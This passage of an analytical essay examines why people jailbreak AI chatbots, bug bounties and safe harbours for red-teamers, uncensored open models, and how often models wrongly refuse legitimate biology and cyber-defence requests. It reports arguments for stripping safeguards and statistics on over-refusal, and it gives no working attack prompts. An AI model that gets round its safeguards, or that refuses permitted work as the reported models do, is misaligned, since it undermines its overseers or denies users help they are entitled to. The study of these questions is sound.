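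Publishing a jailbreak also shows providers what to fix, but in 2023 they could be slow to act. Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that succeeded in at least 95% of tests on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the researchers found that the update did not stop lightly edited versions.

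Copied jailbreaks now stop working sooner, at least on mainstream chatbots. Hughes and colleagues report that since late 2024 forum members have complained that working jailbreaks are hard to find and usually last a few days to a week. This strengthens the case for publishing jailbreaks, but not for models that people can download and run themselves, because the provider can't update copies already on other people's computers. Forum members have turned to sharing old jailbreaks for these models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models can be downloaded this way, so a public post about them could help OpenAI with its next release but could not fix the copies people already had.

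Providers can learn about flaws through private reports as well as public posts. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 0DIN, a bounty programme, had already found 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when one went viral. It had found 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. 0DIN has a commercial interest in private reporting. Its testing of Fable 5 was also shorter than planned, so 11 is a minimum. The fall from 130 to 91 suggests that Anthropic was improving its safeguards, but not that private reports were the reason.

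Private reports are also easier to ignore than viral posts. Shen and colleagues informed five organisations of their findings, including OpenAI, and only one had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted their paper. A viral post also reaches people outside the company who may need to know, such as developers who are about to build a product on the model. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees argued that if nobody knows how to fix a weakness, developers should hear about it so they can avoid building things it would break. This is a better argument for publication than the need for repairs, because a private report would not warn those developers. But they might need only a general warning, not a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

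Publicity can have consequences the poster never intended, but the most dramatic example is doubtful. Schneier (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable three days after its release. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. 0DIN blames the viral jailbreak for the ban. However, Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the White House's report on the matter, said the report was about a test in which IT experts asked Fable to find and repair bugs. On that account, this much less visible test led to the ban, rather than the viral post.

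Resilient Cyber reports that a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, accepts jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. Money alone may not attract status seekers if they can get more attention on X. Letting them publish under their own names or pseudonyms after the provider fixes the flaw would give them some of the recognition they want, although they would lose the excitement of announcing a jailbreak on release day.

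## Objection to refusals

Some people try to get past a refusal because they think the model should have answered. They aren't interested in the safeguard as a puzzle, and they may not tell anyone when they succeed. If the model answered, they would have no reason to attack it, while people who attack for fun or status would no longer have a challenge to enjoy or a success to announce.

People who say a model should have answered have different reasons. A novelist may think the model made a mistake when it refused to write a violent scene. Another user may accept that the refusal followed the provider's rules but think adults should choose what they read. Others deny that companies should set the limits of speech, and a few think the model itself should be free. One person can hold several of these views, but a provider that addresses one may not address the others.

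### The four objections

The mildest complaint is that the model refused by mistake. Eric Hartford makes this complaint about fiction in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. Hartford makes uncensored models by taking models with published weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and altering them so that they rarely refuse. He points out that characters in novels such as Game of Thrones commit rape, torture and murder, but that many models would not help write such scenes. The person in Grosse and Ebert's survey who wanted help with a gory scene had the same complaint, and some of the information seekers may have shared it.

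This complaint is hardest to answer when the provider's own rules seem to allow the request. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one user noted that ChatGPT had permanently ruled out explicit content. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in October 2025 that the company would allow erotica for adults.

People who believe adults should make their own choices object to refusals even when the model has applied the rules correctly. Hartford defends erotic role play as a fair and legal use of a model, whatever other people think of it. He also argues that being curious about how to build a bomb is very different from building one and setting it off. On this view, people should be free to read what they want and are responsible for what they do.

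Hartford's objection to company power is more political. He thought that ChatGPT reflected American popular culture, American law and a progressive bias, and that many open models had inherited these because their makers trained them on text from ChatGPT. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model, because he thought that no single set of values is correct and that, even if one were, OpenAI would have no special claim to it. One reader asked in the comments how Hartford could remove bias without putting his own in its place. The question is fair because a model that answers everything also reflects somebody's view of what a model should do. Hartford's best reply is that he intended an uncensored model as a base to which other people could add their own values.

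The best-known advocate of freedom for the model itself is Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who announced success against OpenAI's gpt-oss models on release day. In a May 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny described finding jailbreaks as "liberating the AI" and said that removing its "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. This is a prudential argument that people shouldn't make an enemy of something that may become powerful. Arguing instead that safeguards wrong the model would require some reason to think a model has interests.

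A jailbreak is an odd way to free a model on either argument, because it gets the model to follow the attacker's wishes instead of the provider's and doesn't show what the model would choose if left alone. Hartford wants something close to the opposite of freedom for the model. He compares it to a toaster or a car and objects to a program on his own computer deciding when to answer him. Still, both men's arguments are reasons to welcome the same uncensored model.

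Neither of them has only principled motives. Pliny told VentureBeat about an intense dislike of being told no and the "personal victory" of beating a company's researchers and resources. Pliny was also doing contract work at the time, some of it red teaming. In the interview, Pliny called safeguards fairly fruitless and wanted them gone, which is hard to reconcile with defending jailbreaking as the best way to find dangerous weaknesses and get them fixed. Yet as far as Pliny knew, no provider had ever fully fixed one of Pliny's jailbreaks.

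Turning down money is better evidence of principle than interview statements are. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny declined to take part in a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic in a dispute that included a demand for the company to publish the data. BT6, a group of 28 hackers that Pliny helps lead, makes open data a condition of its work. Published data would also bring the group recognition, so the refusal doesn't rule out status as a motive, but it suggests that money was not the main one.

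Hartford openly lists his reasons as "science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". One commenter accused him of inventing a cause because he wanted erotic role play. Even if that were true, it would not weaken his arguments.

### The autonomy argument

Many objectors share an argument about personal autonomy, although they seldom set it out in full:

1. The information or story is lawful.
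2. Refusing to provide it protects nobody.
3. The provider has no standing to refuse.
4. Therefore, a person who gets past the refusal wrongs no one.

The argument needs all three premises. If the refusal protects somebody, getting past it may expose that person to harm. If the provider has a right to refuse, getting past the refusal may wrong the provider even when nobody gets hurt.

Hartford supports the premise about lawfulness by saying that neither curiosity nor knowledge is illegal. This is true of violent fiction and nearly everything in a public library, but not in every country or of everything a model can produce. Britain, for example, makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist unless the collector has a reasonable excuse. Models also produce things other than information, such as computer code and letters. A letter that plays on a widow's grief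 to get her savings may break no law until someone sends it, but writing it is most of the work of the fraud.

The claim that refusals protect nobody is more plausible to the person asking, who knows what they intend to do with the answer. The provider doesn't know, and has to choose one response for everybody who sends the same words. Suppose 100,000 people ask a question, ten of them would misuse the answer, and having it raises each of those ten people's chance of success by one percentage point. Answering everyone causes 0.1 extra successful misuses on average. Refusing inconveniences the other 99,990 people, which achieves very little if the misuse is a cruel prank but is easily justified if it is starting an epidemic.

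An objector can reply that the one percentage point is too high. When a detailed answer is already in print, a refusal may make no difference to a determined person, which would bring the sum close to zero. This reply is good for gory fiction and textbook chemistry, but weaker for help that a book can't give, such as finding the error in a particular person's failed attempt. The premise therefore depends on how much the answer adds to what the person could already do, and a general belief in freedom to read can't settle that.

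Some refusals are also meant to protect the user or someone the output depicts. An adult can reasonably resent being treated like a child, but a provider often can't tell which users are children. And a user's freedom to choose doesn't extend to making sexual images of somebody else, as users of xAI's chatbot Grok did.

Hartford's argument against the provider's standing is that he owns his computer, so the model on it should do what he wants. That is persuasive for a model he runs himself, but it doesn't justify jailbreaking ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Hartford more or less agrees, since in the same essay he calls it "unarguably a good thing" for public chatbots to resist dangerous questions and says that refusals also protect the company legally and politically.

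The user of a hosted chatbot has agreed to terms of use, which commonly forbid getting around safeguards. Objectors may answer that nobody reads the terms or can negotiate them. But a ghostwriter may turn down a job without proving that the book would hurt anyone, and it isn't obvious why a company should have less freedom to decline. Size might be a reason, because if a few companies controlled most people's access to information, their refusals would work more like laws than like one writer's preferences. That argument has limited force as long as people can get a different model from somebody else, and switching is also a way to get an answer without breaking an agreement.

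Refusals are harder to defend when they serve the provider's own interests. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it limits Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. The company's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms, but the limit also hampers its rivals. Anthropic is probably entitled to refuse, since a business may decline to help its competitors. Giving customers worse help without telling them is harder to justify, because customers who don't know about it can't take the work elsewhere.

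The autonomy argument is strongest when the provider's published rules allow the request and the output stays private. The novelist who rephrases a request for a murder scene gets something the provider was willing to supply, and any wrong to the provider is slight. The argument is much weaker when the attacker publishes a method that works on many subjects, because the people who copy it may have other motives. If a provider responds with stricter safeguards, other users may also get more mistaken refusals.

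### How often models refuse by mistake

Mistaken refusals have become rare on everyday subjects. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several public sets of harmless prompts in August 2026. One set, XSTest, contains safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process. Another, FalseReject, is much harder. Anthropic likewise reports very low rates of mistaken refusal for Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and political bias.

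Biology is very different. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. Each set of three prompts asked for the same kind of task and changed only the protein: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or a microbe under the strictest controls. The researchers work at a company and had run into refusals of such requests themselves, so they had a stake in the result, but three models from uninvolved companies graded the responses.

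Cybersecurity and biology questions also set off the safeguards on Fable 5, which at launch passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how often Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, encountered this.

| Requests | Model | Share refused or passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe questions with alarming wording (XSTest), from Jordan | Six models | 0.4% to 2.8% |
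| Harder safe questions (FalseReject), from Jordan | Six models | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| A subset of the harmless biology prompts, from Weidener and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| The same biology prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| Ten tests of economically useful work, from *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Claude Fable 5 | About 8% |

None of these figures is the rate an ordinary user would see, because researchers write such prompts to provoke mistakes and few people design proteins. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary from June 2026, says that Fable 5 passed on around 5% of ordinary requests and that most of these were not malicious. Its author had run into the problem only when asking Fable about Fable's own documentation.

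A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a good one, since a model could get it by answering everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculated Youden's J, here the share of high-risk prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the high-risk prompts, so its extra refusals don't seem to have made it safer on this test. Even the high-risk prompts may have good uses, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment.

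Hartford's novelist therefore has less reason to complain than in 2023, while a biologist may have more. But a biologist who is wrongly refused can use a different model instead of trying to break the safeguards. Refusal rates across the 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and Weidener and colleagues treat the choice of model as the practical decision a researcher faces. Choosing another model is easier for someone starting a project than for someone whose employer has already built its software around one. In an automated workflow, a single refusal can stop the whole job.

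Anthropic accepts some mistaken refusals on purpose. It says the classifiers for Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, will keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution" because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. It also says Fable 5.1 mistakenly blocks fewer uses than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. Refusing harmful requests more reliably can increase these mistakes. On one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

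### How providers have responded

OpenAI has tried to make refusal less of a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) illustrates the problem with a question about igniting fireworks, which might come from somebody planning a holiday display or somebody building a bomb. Under the company's older method, the model judged how harmful the request looked and then either answered fully or refused. With GPT-5, OpenAI began to train on the safety of the answer instead. The training penalises answers that break the safety rules, with heavier penalties for more severe breaches. It rewards answers within the rules for being helpful, either by doing what the user asked or by explaining what the model can't do and offering a safe alternative.

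OpenAI found that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model, and that its unsafe answers were less severe. But the helpfulness score covered only safe answers and gave credit for well-explained refusals, so it doesn't measure how often people got the help they asked for. In the fireworks example, o3 gave the full calculation, while GPT-5 declined and suggested manuals and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed pyrotechnician might well prefer o3. The newer method gives people more than a bare refusal, which may weaken the complaint about mistakes, but it can also withhold details that an adult has a legitimate use for.

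OpenAI has also changed its written rules, which it publishes in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, the company embraced "intellectual freedom" and said that the Spec now covered all the intended reasons for its models to refuse. Objectors could then appeal to the Spec, because a refusal for any other reason was a mistake by OpenAI's own standard. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, notes that the rules allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts.

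OpenAI went further in October 2025 and then retreated. Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* recounts that he promised erotica for verified adults from December, under the principle of treating adults like adults. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, pointed out that the company was already under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

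By March 2026, the plan had shrunk to text only, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that OpenAI's own council on wellbeing appeared to oppose even that. The company postponed the launch, saying it still believed in the principle but needed more time, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month it dropped the plan, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Investors were nervous after the trouble with Grok, and OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

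OpenAI accepted that adults may read erotica, but gave up on allowing it because it could not limit access to adults and because the business risk was too high. An adult who gets a refusal today can fairly say that OpenAI has conceded the argument, though OpenAI can fairly reply that it doesn't know the person is an adult.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the rules had been reorganised around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. The company wants models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what somebody "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but the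 user decides whether to send it.

Mowshowitz also found that the firmest prohibitions had not changed. The warning about paternalism applies to a model's guesses about its user, and OpenAI can still set limits for everyone. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

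### Who would still object

Fewer mistaken refusals would probably shrink this group of attackers, because most people who argue with a chatbot seem to want one particular answer. A novelist who wants a murder scene, for example, stops trying once the chatbot writes it. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. A provider could do so fairly easily by relaxing one rule, then checking whether attempts to get past safeguards on that subject fell and whether the same accounts moved on to another subject.

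Even a model that enforced a ban on erotica without error would face the objection that adults should be free to choose for themselves. Reliable age checks would answer much of this objection, though they would burden people who don't want to prove who they are. They would not satisfy someone who thinks adults should also be able to read bomb-making instructions.

Better rules can't satisfy people who object to companies making the rules. Even if OpenAI copied all of Hartford's preferences into its Model Spec, it would still be the one deciding. Letting users choose among models with different values would come closer to what he asked for. Pliny's hope of removing the model's chains is incompatible with any safeguards, and Pliny's dislike of being told no might last as long as the model refused anything.

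Having fewer casual objectors would make providers' job somewhat easier. If 90 out of 100 attempts come from people with an innocent request, staff looking for dangerous attempts have to sort through many harmless ones. If better models prevented 80 of those 90, the ten harmful or doubtful attempts would make up half of the total. But the remaining objectors would be the most committed, and some of them publish things that other people can use.

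### Why objectors publish uncensored models

Unlike someone who wants a single answer, a person who thinks everybody should be able to get the answers that models refuse to give gains little from getting them privately. Hartford writes that the open-source community should build, publish and maintain uncensored models. His plan for letting each group add its own values also requires publication, because other people need the base model first. By 2023 he had released at least four uncensored models, and he wrote his essay because many people had asked him how he made them.

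Pliny and John V, another member of BT6, gave Latent Space a further argument for working in the open. They said that safeguards on a model are "security theater" because open models follow close behind closed ones, and that real safety work has to happen in the physical world and in the systems around the model. If they are right, an uncensored model adds little danger. But open models follow close behind partly because people choose to release them, and anyone who removes the safeguards from one helps make their prediction true.

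It is hard to judge how long an uncensored model's effects will last from the hours a person puts into making it. A jailbreak for a hosted chatbot needs regular repair because the provider keeps changing the safeguards, but downloaded copies of an uncensored model keep working even if its maker loses interest, changes their mind or deletes the original. A few weeks of work by someone who sincerely believes in free speech can therefore have longer-lasting effects than years of daily attempts by someone with worse intentions.

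Hartford tells users that they are responsible for what they do with a model, as they would be with a knife or a car. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but he cannot enforce it. One commenter on his essay thanked him for helping with their research, and another offered powerful hardware to train an uncensored model for programming, without mentioning a purpose. Some businesses sell access to unrestricted chatbots, and a free uncensored model saves them work.

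Hartford considered the opposing case in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, a reply that he asked GPT-4 to write and then published. It began with the risk of misuse. He found some validity on both sides but concluded that his own argument was stronger and "of course, correct". The models he had released by then probably posed little risk, because they were modest even by the standards of 2023 and an altered model can't help with much that the original was too weak to do. But the same principle would lead someone to publish an uncensored version of a far more capable model, and the harm would then depend on that model's abilities and on who downloaded it, not on the publisher's motives.

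## Security research

Security researchers look for weaknesses so that somebody can fix them. Someone who treats breaking safeguards as a game can stop once the model gives a forbidden answer, but a researcher still has to report the weakness to people who can fix it. Many researchers attack the model itself. Others use a model to look for flaws in ordinary software, and run into safeguards meant to stop criminals from doing the same.

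### Who does the research

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) sorts testers by their independence from the provider into staff, contractors, and people with no contract. The provider authorizes and pays its staff and contractors, but it also decides what they work on. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks outside testers through an application process and commissions their work, which for some is only five to ten hours a year.

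Academics usually need something to publish, which gives them a reason to prefer famous systems and surprising failures, but they can still publish if the provider repairs the flaw.

Bounty hunters earn money for valid reports, so it can be hard to tell them from people who attack models for profit. One test is whether they would still report a flaw to the provider if a criminal offered more for it, which would suggest they want it fixed and aren't just after the money. The provider doesn't need to know a hunter's motive as long as its bounty is the best offer.

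Some unpaid volunteers told Inie and colleagues that they worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. Their fears may go well beyond any one flaw. A volunteer who thinks chatbots will flood the internet with fraud won't be much reassured when a provider blocks one jailbreak, and may want the product withdrawn. Such volunteers are probably more likely than paid testers to clash with the provider over what counts as a fix.

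### Signs of good faith

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses what they learn mainly to make people safer. *Safe Harbor*, guidance for companies and researchers from the reporting platform HackerOne, uses almost the same wording and adds that research done for extortion is not in good faith.

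This definition depends mainly on purpose, but in practice companies look at whether the person had permission, how much they took, and whom they told. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, quoted by CyberScoop, researchers should do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists similar duties. Testers who come across other people's data should stop, report it at once and delete any copies. All testers should report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

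Someone might jailbreak a chatbot without permission and against its terms of use, extract just enough to show that the safeguard failed, tell the provider, and wait 90 days before writing about it. This person seems to meet the Justice Department's definition, which doesn't mention permission. Lack of permission is also weak evidence of a bad motive when a provider offers no way to get it. Longpre and colleagues found that in early 2024 the terms of most leading providers prohibited jailbreaking, and that the protections some offered to security researchers mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins.

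They give a real example in which the motives are less clear. The artist Reid Southen, one of their co-authors, tested the image generator Midjourney with Gary Marcus and found that it reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account without warning or explanation. Southen had a personal stake in copyright as an artist, and he and Marcus published their findings in a magazine. But a stake in the result doesn't make the research dishonest, and the public report was useful to other artists, who could have done nothing about a flaw that only Midjourney knew of.

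An authorized tester who joins a private bounty, reports a jailbreak, and posts the full text online a week later has broken the agreement and may have helped people with worse motives. A general warning would have been enough to alert developers, so posting the full text looks more like a bid for status. If the provider had ignored the report for three months, publication would have been within the usual rules.

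What people do with their findings is therefore better evidence of their motive than whether they had permission to look. But providers don't yet have this evidence when their model answers or refuses a request, and up to that point an honest tester and a thief may have behaved identically.

### What pay and rules do to effort

Bounties and contests are among the few settings where a provider can count how many people try to break its safeguards and for how many hours. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on two tests of filters designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to every question on a list.

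For the earlier test, Anthropic invited outside jailbreakers and offered them up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, an average of about 16 hours each, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless questions, so it was probably harder to jailbreak than a product customers would accept.

Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions arranged as levels. 13,960 people tried it and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic based its main results on the 339 who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 of those hours, or 11 hours each, compared with roughly half an hour for everyone else. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since people who gave up after a few minutes were unlikely to pass a level. Still, 2.4% of the participants did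 over a third of the work, so the number of people who try to break a safeguard is a poor measure of how much determined effort goes into breaking it.

The contest began without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prize may explain the later successes, but so may the extra time participants had to build on what they had learned, since the filters stayed the same throughout. Anthropic did not publish how many hours participants spent each day, which would show whether they worked harder after the announcement.

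The prizes can't have been good pay for most people. Anthropic added awards for the two finishers who didn't qualify for the original prizes, bringing the total to $55,000. Split among all 339 participants, the money would have come to about $15 an hour, but 335 of them got nothing. People who kept going presumably overestimated their chances or had other reasons, such as enjoying the puzzle, hoping for recognition, or wanting the filters to work.

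Contest and bounty rules also affect what people work on. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Participants who wanted the money had to ignore partial successes, even if they agreed with him. In the public contest, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, which is much slower and harder. Contest hours therefore measure how long it takes to satisfy a grader, and they greatly understate the work facing someone who wanted a weapon.

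OpenAI has run a series of bounties on biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed a month later and also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer every question with several different jailbreaks, which partly addressed Willison's objection. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) did not offer this fixed prize, though OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial wins. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward.

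| Programme | Who could take part | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty | Invited testers | 10 | Up to $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Anyone | 8 | $20,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, from September 2025 | Accepted applicants | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Accepted applicants | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Not stated | $50,000 |

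OpenAI gave no reason for the increase. It may have expected universal jailbreaks to take more work or wanted to attract better testers. The July announcement does not give the number of participants or any results, so it is impossible to tell whether higher rewards have led to more effort.

Participants in the permanent programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. This protects the public from copied jailbreaks, but it puts off people who want an audience or, like Pliny, want the data published. After its public contest, Anthropic similarly limited its next bounty to invited participants so that staff could respond quickly to submissions, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Private programmes may well produce better reports, but outsiders learn less from them about what people will do for money. The most detailed figures on participants' effort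 still come from the two tests that Anthropic reported in February 2025.

### The dispute over legal protection

A tester outside these programmes can lose an account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues, who were mostly academics with experience of testing AI systems, knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They argued that fear of reprisals led some researchers to share findings with only a few people or to study less dangerous problems. They acknowledged that their evidence came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research. The evidence therefore leaves out anyone who had given up, and can't show how common the fear was.

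They asked providers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a provider would not sue people who tested in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. This would mainly remove the threat of claims under American laws against unauthorised computer access and getting around copyright protections. It would not protect anyone from criminal charges, and some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to produce even for a test. Under a technical safe harbour, the provider would try not to suspend good-faith testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

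Criminals might try to claim the same protection, so Longpre and colleagues propose that it depend on a person's conduct, judged afterwards. Anyone who stole data or never reported the flaw would have no protection, whatever they called themselves.

This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a company decides whether to sue after it has seen what the person did. It is less convincing for suspensions, because if someone repeatedly asks for help with a nerve agent, the provider has to act before it knows whether a report will follow. Wrongly suspending a researcher for a month does less damage than waiting a month to stop a poisoner. Longpre and colleagues accept that the hard part is telling researchers from malicious users. They suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that independent reviewers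 could hear appeals.

Providers say they welcome outside testers, but have wanted to control the terms of testing. OpenAI says it values hackers who act in good faith. Anthropic's policy, according to CyberScoop, supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Yet Longpre and colleagues pointed out that in early 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company has an interest in that decision, especially when the finding is embarrassing. The prohibitions in providers' terms of service deter misuse and give providers grounds to close criminals' accounts. But a provider could keep those prohibitions and promise not to use them against people who follow its disclosure rules.

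OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 proposal and extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. Longpre et al. (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, then called for providers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and to legally protect the people who send them. In an April 2025 talk of the same name, Longpre contrasted ordinary software, where Google alone had paid researchers $12 million in the previous year, with AI, where researchers got neither legal protection nor much money for most flaws.

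In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers research on how AI systems behave, including attempts to get past safeguards, while a separate HackerOne safe harbour covers traditional security flaws. Companies that adopt the AI version promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company can't decide alone what counts as good faith, and can't withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. This addresses two of the main complaints from 2024, but only at companies that adopt the safe harbour. Some doubt also remains about criminal law, because HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. A company's promise not to take legal action also doesn't prevent an automated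 system from suspending a researcher's account.

### Impostors and refused defenders

Criminals can easily claim to be security researchers, and spies have made that claim to a model. Some impostors also do real security research. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. The same person appeared to study other people's bounty reports for information about targets. If the extortionist did collect the bounties, they could have produced payment records that looked like proof of good faith.

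Treating such claims as suspect can lead models to refuse people who make them honestly. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models in the study refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software.

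The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorisation, compared with 11.6% of other requests. A follow-up test suggested that the claim itself accounted for much of the difference, though students may also have been more likely to mention authorisation when asking for something risky. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers identified both refusals and claims of authorisation by keyword, which will have misclassified some requests.

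More recent complaints suggest that the problem persists. In 2026, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its own systems when commercial models refused to examine the attackers' commands. Forkast reports that the team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. According to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology company WWT, this reduced days of work to hours. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one. A defender who does so has no reason to jailbreak anything. However, the commercial provider can no longer see the work, and an attacker can download the same model.

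Researchers disagree about what models should consider instead of a stated purpose. Campbell and colleagues want them to infer intent from the wider conversation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, prefer to judge the technical content of the request. They would consider how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much damage it could do and how complex the task is, and weigh these against the answer's value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Under this approach, lying about your motive gains you nothing. But estimating how often legitimate users ask for something partly means estimating why people ask. And when the same answer would be very useful to both a defender and a thief, its content won't show which of them is asking.

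Anthropic's investigators no longer require clear intent before treating a case as a concern. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored each of the 832 banned accounts in the company's study by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. If they had multiplied the three, a curious novice who accidentally made a self-spreading attack program would have scored zero for lack of intent to harm. Investigators can therefore use the score to decide which cases deserve attention, but not to identify who is malicious.

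### Checking identity instead of motive

Providers have increasingly responded to the impostor problem by verifying users' identities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, which the user may intend to fix or exploit. Under OpenAI's scheme, verified users get fewer refusals on such work. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned in April 2026 to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was offering its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

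The two approaches have since moved closer together. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* says that, from October 2026, individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key as well as an identity check. Anthropic has opened its scheme to individuals and now includes Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, sets out three levels of access:

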